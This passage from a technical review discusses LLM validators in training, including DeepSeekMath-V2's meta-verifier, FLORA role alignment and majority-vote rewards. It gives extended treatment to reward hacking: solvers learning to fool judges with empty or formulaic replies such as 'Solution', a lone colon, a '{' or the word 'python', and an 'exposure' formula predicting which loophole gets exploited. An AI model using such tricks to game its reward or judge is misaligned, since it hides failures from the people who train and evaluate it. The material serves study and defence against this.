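| Qwen2-7B, re-solving | 90.2% | 32.6% | 2.8 |
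| Qwen2-7B, no re-solving | 76.2% | 30.0% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, re-solving | 91.2% | 43.3% | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no re-solving | 82.8% | 32.0% | 2.6 |

When the validator checked an answer without solving the problem again, its approval was more informative for two of the three models, but all three also rejected more right answers. A builder can read a sample of critiques to see whether the validator is checking the answer or re-solving the problem.

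Imitation raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH test from 51.0% to 81.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. Most of that gain can't be due to checking, because Qwen's own instruction-trained version of the model scored 83.2%. Llama-3.1-8B is a fairer test because it had already been instruction-trained. Its accuracy rose from 48.0% to 49.6% with imitation and to 55.0% with reinforcement learning.

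### DeepSeekMath-V2

SCoRe and S²R both used known answers to calculate rewards. A proof can't be marked by comparing a final number, so Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a validator to supply the reward. The method works as follows:

1. A model writes proofs for problems drawn from 17,503 competition questions, and experts mark a sample 1, 0.5 or 0, on the scale that NVIDIA's Olympiad system also used.
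2. The validator learns to write a critique and predict the expert's score. Its reward is 1 minus the difference between the two scores.
3. A critique checker, which the paper calls a "meta-verifier", learns from expert ratings of critiques. It judges whether the reported faults are real and justify the score.
4. The validator trains again, with its reward multiplied by the critique checker's rating.
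5. The solver writes a proof and then assesses it. The validator's score for the proof makes up 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment makes up 24%.
6. The improved solver writes proofs that are harder to check. The system labels these with many more checks, and they become training data for the next validator.

Without the critique checker, a validator can earn full marks on a proof that deserves 0 by predicting 0 and citing a fault that doesn't exist. With the checker, the average quality rating of critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the checker also produced those ratings, so they may overstate the improvement.

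The solver tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the validator easily found flaws, so the new reward encourages accurate self-assessment. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment receives 1. A worthless proof receives up to 0.24 if the self-assessment identifies the faults, and 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. NVIDIA reused this reward to train the Nemotron checkpoints described earlier.

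To label a new proof, the system collects many critiques and has the critique checker judge each reported fault several times. If the checker confirms enough of the harshest critiques, the proof gets their score. If it confirms no faults, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two training iterations, these automatic labels replaced human marking entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a rate. The method fails when every critique misses an error, because the system then labels the proof as correct and trains the next validator to pass it.

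For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. Mathematical experts marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

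These results are much stronger than some others in the paper because humans did the marking. DeepSeek's own validator did the marking in the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 other problems, and in the test showing that repeated revision improved proofs. The solver had been trained to satisfy earlier versions of that validator, so both results could partly reflect errors the validator misses.

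The competition results also don't show how much the training contributed. Huang and Yang's pipeline solved five of the same six Olympiad problems with models that had no special training for the loop. Both systems used a lot of compute, and Shao and colleagues did not run the same search with a model that lacked the special training.

Training on marked proofs may also teach a validator to judge style. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a Qwen3 validator on about 3,000 marked proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54% on a separate set of proofs. On problems with known final answers, the share rose only from 60% to 63%, and the validator accepted 17% of solutions with correct answers, down from 67%. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had mostly learned to notice missing justifications, not mathematical errors.

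### Training the two roles to agree

The same model can favor an answer as a solver and reject it as a validator. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to remove such disagreements.

The two roles shouldn't agree completely. Asked what to call a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart, a solver will write "heart attack" far more often than "myocardial infarction", but a validator should approve both. The method, called FLORA, corrects for how common an answer is:

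corrected score = log P(answer, when asked for a right one) − log P(answer, when asked for a wrong one)

Suppose the solver gives "heart attack" a probability of 40% when asked for a right answer and 0.4% when asked for a wrong one. For "myocardial infarction", the figures are 1% and 0.01%. Both ratios are 100, so the two answers get the same corrected score. A version that needs less compute replaces the wrong-answer probability with the answer's probability when no question is given.

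FLORA then trains the solver to rank pairs of answers as the validator does. It also trains both roles on answers with known labels, and drops pairs in which the validator's preference would push a right answer down or a wrong one up.

On a test of following instructions, the chance that Gemma-2-9B's corrected score ranked a right answer above a wrong one rose from 78.2% before training to 85.1% after, so the validator did not get worse. An older method, which trained only on examples where the two roles already agreed, lowered the figure to 58.7%. In one of the programming tests, training on the labels alone scored 94.1%, compared with 88.9% for FLORA, so the labels may account for a good part of the benefit.

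These scores are for fixed lists of answers, most of which the tested model did not write. Rodriguez and colleagues don't show that a model's own answers get better, so FLORA's value to a loop is still unknown.

Whether agreement raises accuracy depends on which role is right more often when they disagree. Suppose the two roles disagree about 100 pairs of answers and the validator is right about 70 of them. If the solver adopts all of the validator's preferences, it improves on 70 pairs and gets worse on 30. The validator will approve those 30 new mistakes because they match its own preferences. If the validator had been right about only 40 pairs, training would have produced the same perfect agreement but reduced the solver's accuracy.

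Training a solver on its own majority vote increases this risk, because an answer is rewarded only for agreeing with the majority. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in training rewards, including several of this kind of training. In one study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong majority and so earned no reward. Training on small sets of problems can therefore help, and it raised one model's AIME score from 12.9% to 40.2%. In longer training, the answers converge, and wrong answers become more likely to match a wrong majority. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% in about 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising.

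A small amount of outside evidence can prevent much of this. In one study in the review, rewarding the majority answer only if it passed a proof check in Lean worked about as well as using the true answers. In another, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only if the researchers chose the problems carefully.

### When the solver learns what the validator wrongly accepts

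A false acceptance in an ordinary loop returns one wrong answer, but in training it also makes similar answers more likely. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solver whose replies shrank to phrases of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The validator, Qwen2.5-72B, rewarded them even though it had the correct answer to compare them with. GPT-4o accepted a lone colon as a correct answer up to 35% of the time, depending on the test. These validators are old, but the same thing can happen with any validator that wrongly accepts a reply the solver can learn to write.

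Random errors do much less harm, because the solver can't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. A Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the validator accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the solver did not exploit it.

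*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a solver against seven flawed validators while an exact program scored every answer. The solver exploited validators that gave too much credit. Validator errors that didn't change the ranking of answers, including those made by a language-model judge, were harmless.

A more accurate validator can be easier to exploit. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a small validator to recognize more correct answers. The improved validator did better on a fixed test, but a solver trained against it learned to exploit it, while a solver trained against the original did not. The solver's best accuracy was 55.6% with the improved validator and 57.3% with the original.

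Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, explain this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = answers per training step × share that use the trick × false acceptance rate for the trick

Suppose the solver generates 256 answers per training step. If 2% of them use a trick that the validator accepts 60% of the time, that trick is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A trick that the validator accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of answers is rewarded about 1.2 times. The solver should therefore learn to exploit the first trick sooner, even though the second has a higher acceptance rate.

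In 12 of their 36 main runs, the solver learned to exploit a trick. The first trick it learned always had the highest exposure, but it had the highest false acceptance rate in only six of those runs. Exposure also explains Huang and colleagues' result. Their improved validator was more accurate overall, but it accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

All the exploitation was on hard problems. This training method compares each answer with others to the same problem, so an accepted answer gets more weight when few others pass. In a group of eight, a single accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5, while if six are accepted, each gets about 0.5. On a hard problem, an answer that exploits the check may be the only one that passes, in which case it gets the larger weight.

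Lyu and colleagues taught the solver the tricks before training, because it almost never used them otherwise. In three runs without this preparation, the solver did not exploit any tricks in 300 steps. The results therefore predict which trick a solver will exploit first, but not how often solvers exploit tricks in ordinary training.

Researchers disagree about whether training makes such errors more common or the trained model just inherits them from the original. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) found more exploitation when the same shortcut worked across more questions. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model, so the solver must have been applying what it learned on one question to others. But Gupta and Joshi describe a study of faulty program tests in which wrong acceptances did not increase over 800 steps. Those faults may have been too specific to individual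 tasks for a solver to learn a general trick.

### Protecting the training reward

As with drift, detecting this kind of exploitation requires a measurement that training doesn't use. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained solvers to answer medical and science questions. A validator gave credit for each criterion an answer met, and three stronger models from different companies judged the same answers without affecting the reward.

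With GPT-4o-mini as the validator, the reward for medical answers kept rising, but the share of newly earned credits that all three outside models rejected also rose, from 39% to 65%. The solver's score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the validator, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the benchmark score kept rising. A common validator error was giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements.

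A builder can run this kind of comparison at regular intervals and stop training when the reward rises but the outside score doesn't. If outside judgments are too expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues offer a substitute. The solver writes answers with the criteria in its prompt, and the code then measures the gap between how likely the solver is to produce those answers with the criteria and without them. When that gap stops shrinking, the solver has probably stopped learning from the criteria. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the outside score's peak.

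Training the validator on known tricks also helps. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, labeled these openings as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The new validators almost never accepted the tricks, including ones they had not seen, and the smaller one agreed with people as much as before. However, Zhao and colleagues did not train a solver against these validators. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, similar training prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other short replies that the improved validators accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

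Blocking one trick may lead the solver to another. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one known trick, the solver exploited a different one, and exposure predicted which one in three of four runs. A builder should therefore look for the next trick before training resumes, by sampling a few thousand of the solver's answers and testing the validator on any that are empty or formulaic.

A simple extra check can be enough to stop a specific exploit. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its output with increasingly complex code, which led the validator to accept wrong results. Adding a check of the output's style stopped this behavior.

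Occasional exact checks are less effective than they sound. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, an exact check on every tenth training step let a stalled solver recover slowly. Preventing a collapse took a check on every second step, and even then the solver kept producing the trick.

No validator can make up for criteria that leave out something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, even the solver trained with the stronger validator gave answers that were more complete but less accurate and less concise than the untrained model's. Strong models that used the criteria preferred the trained solver's answers, while strong models that judged overall quality preferred the untrained model's.
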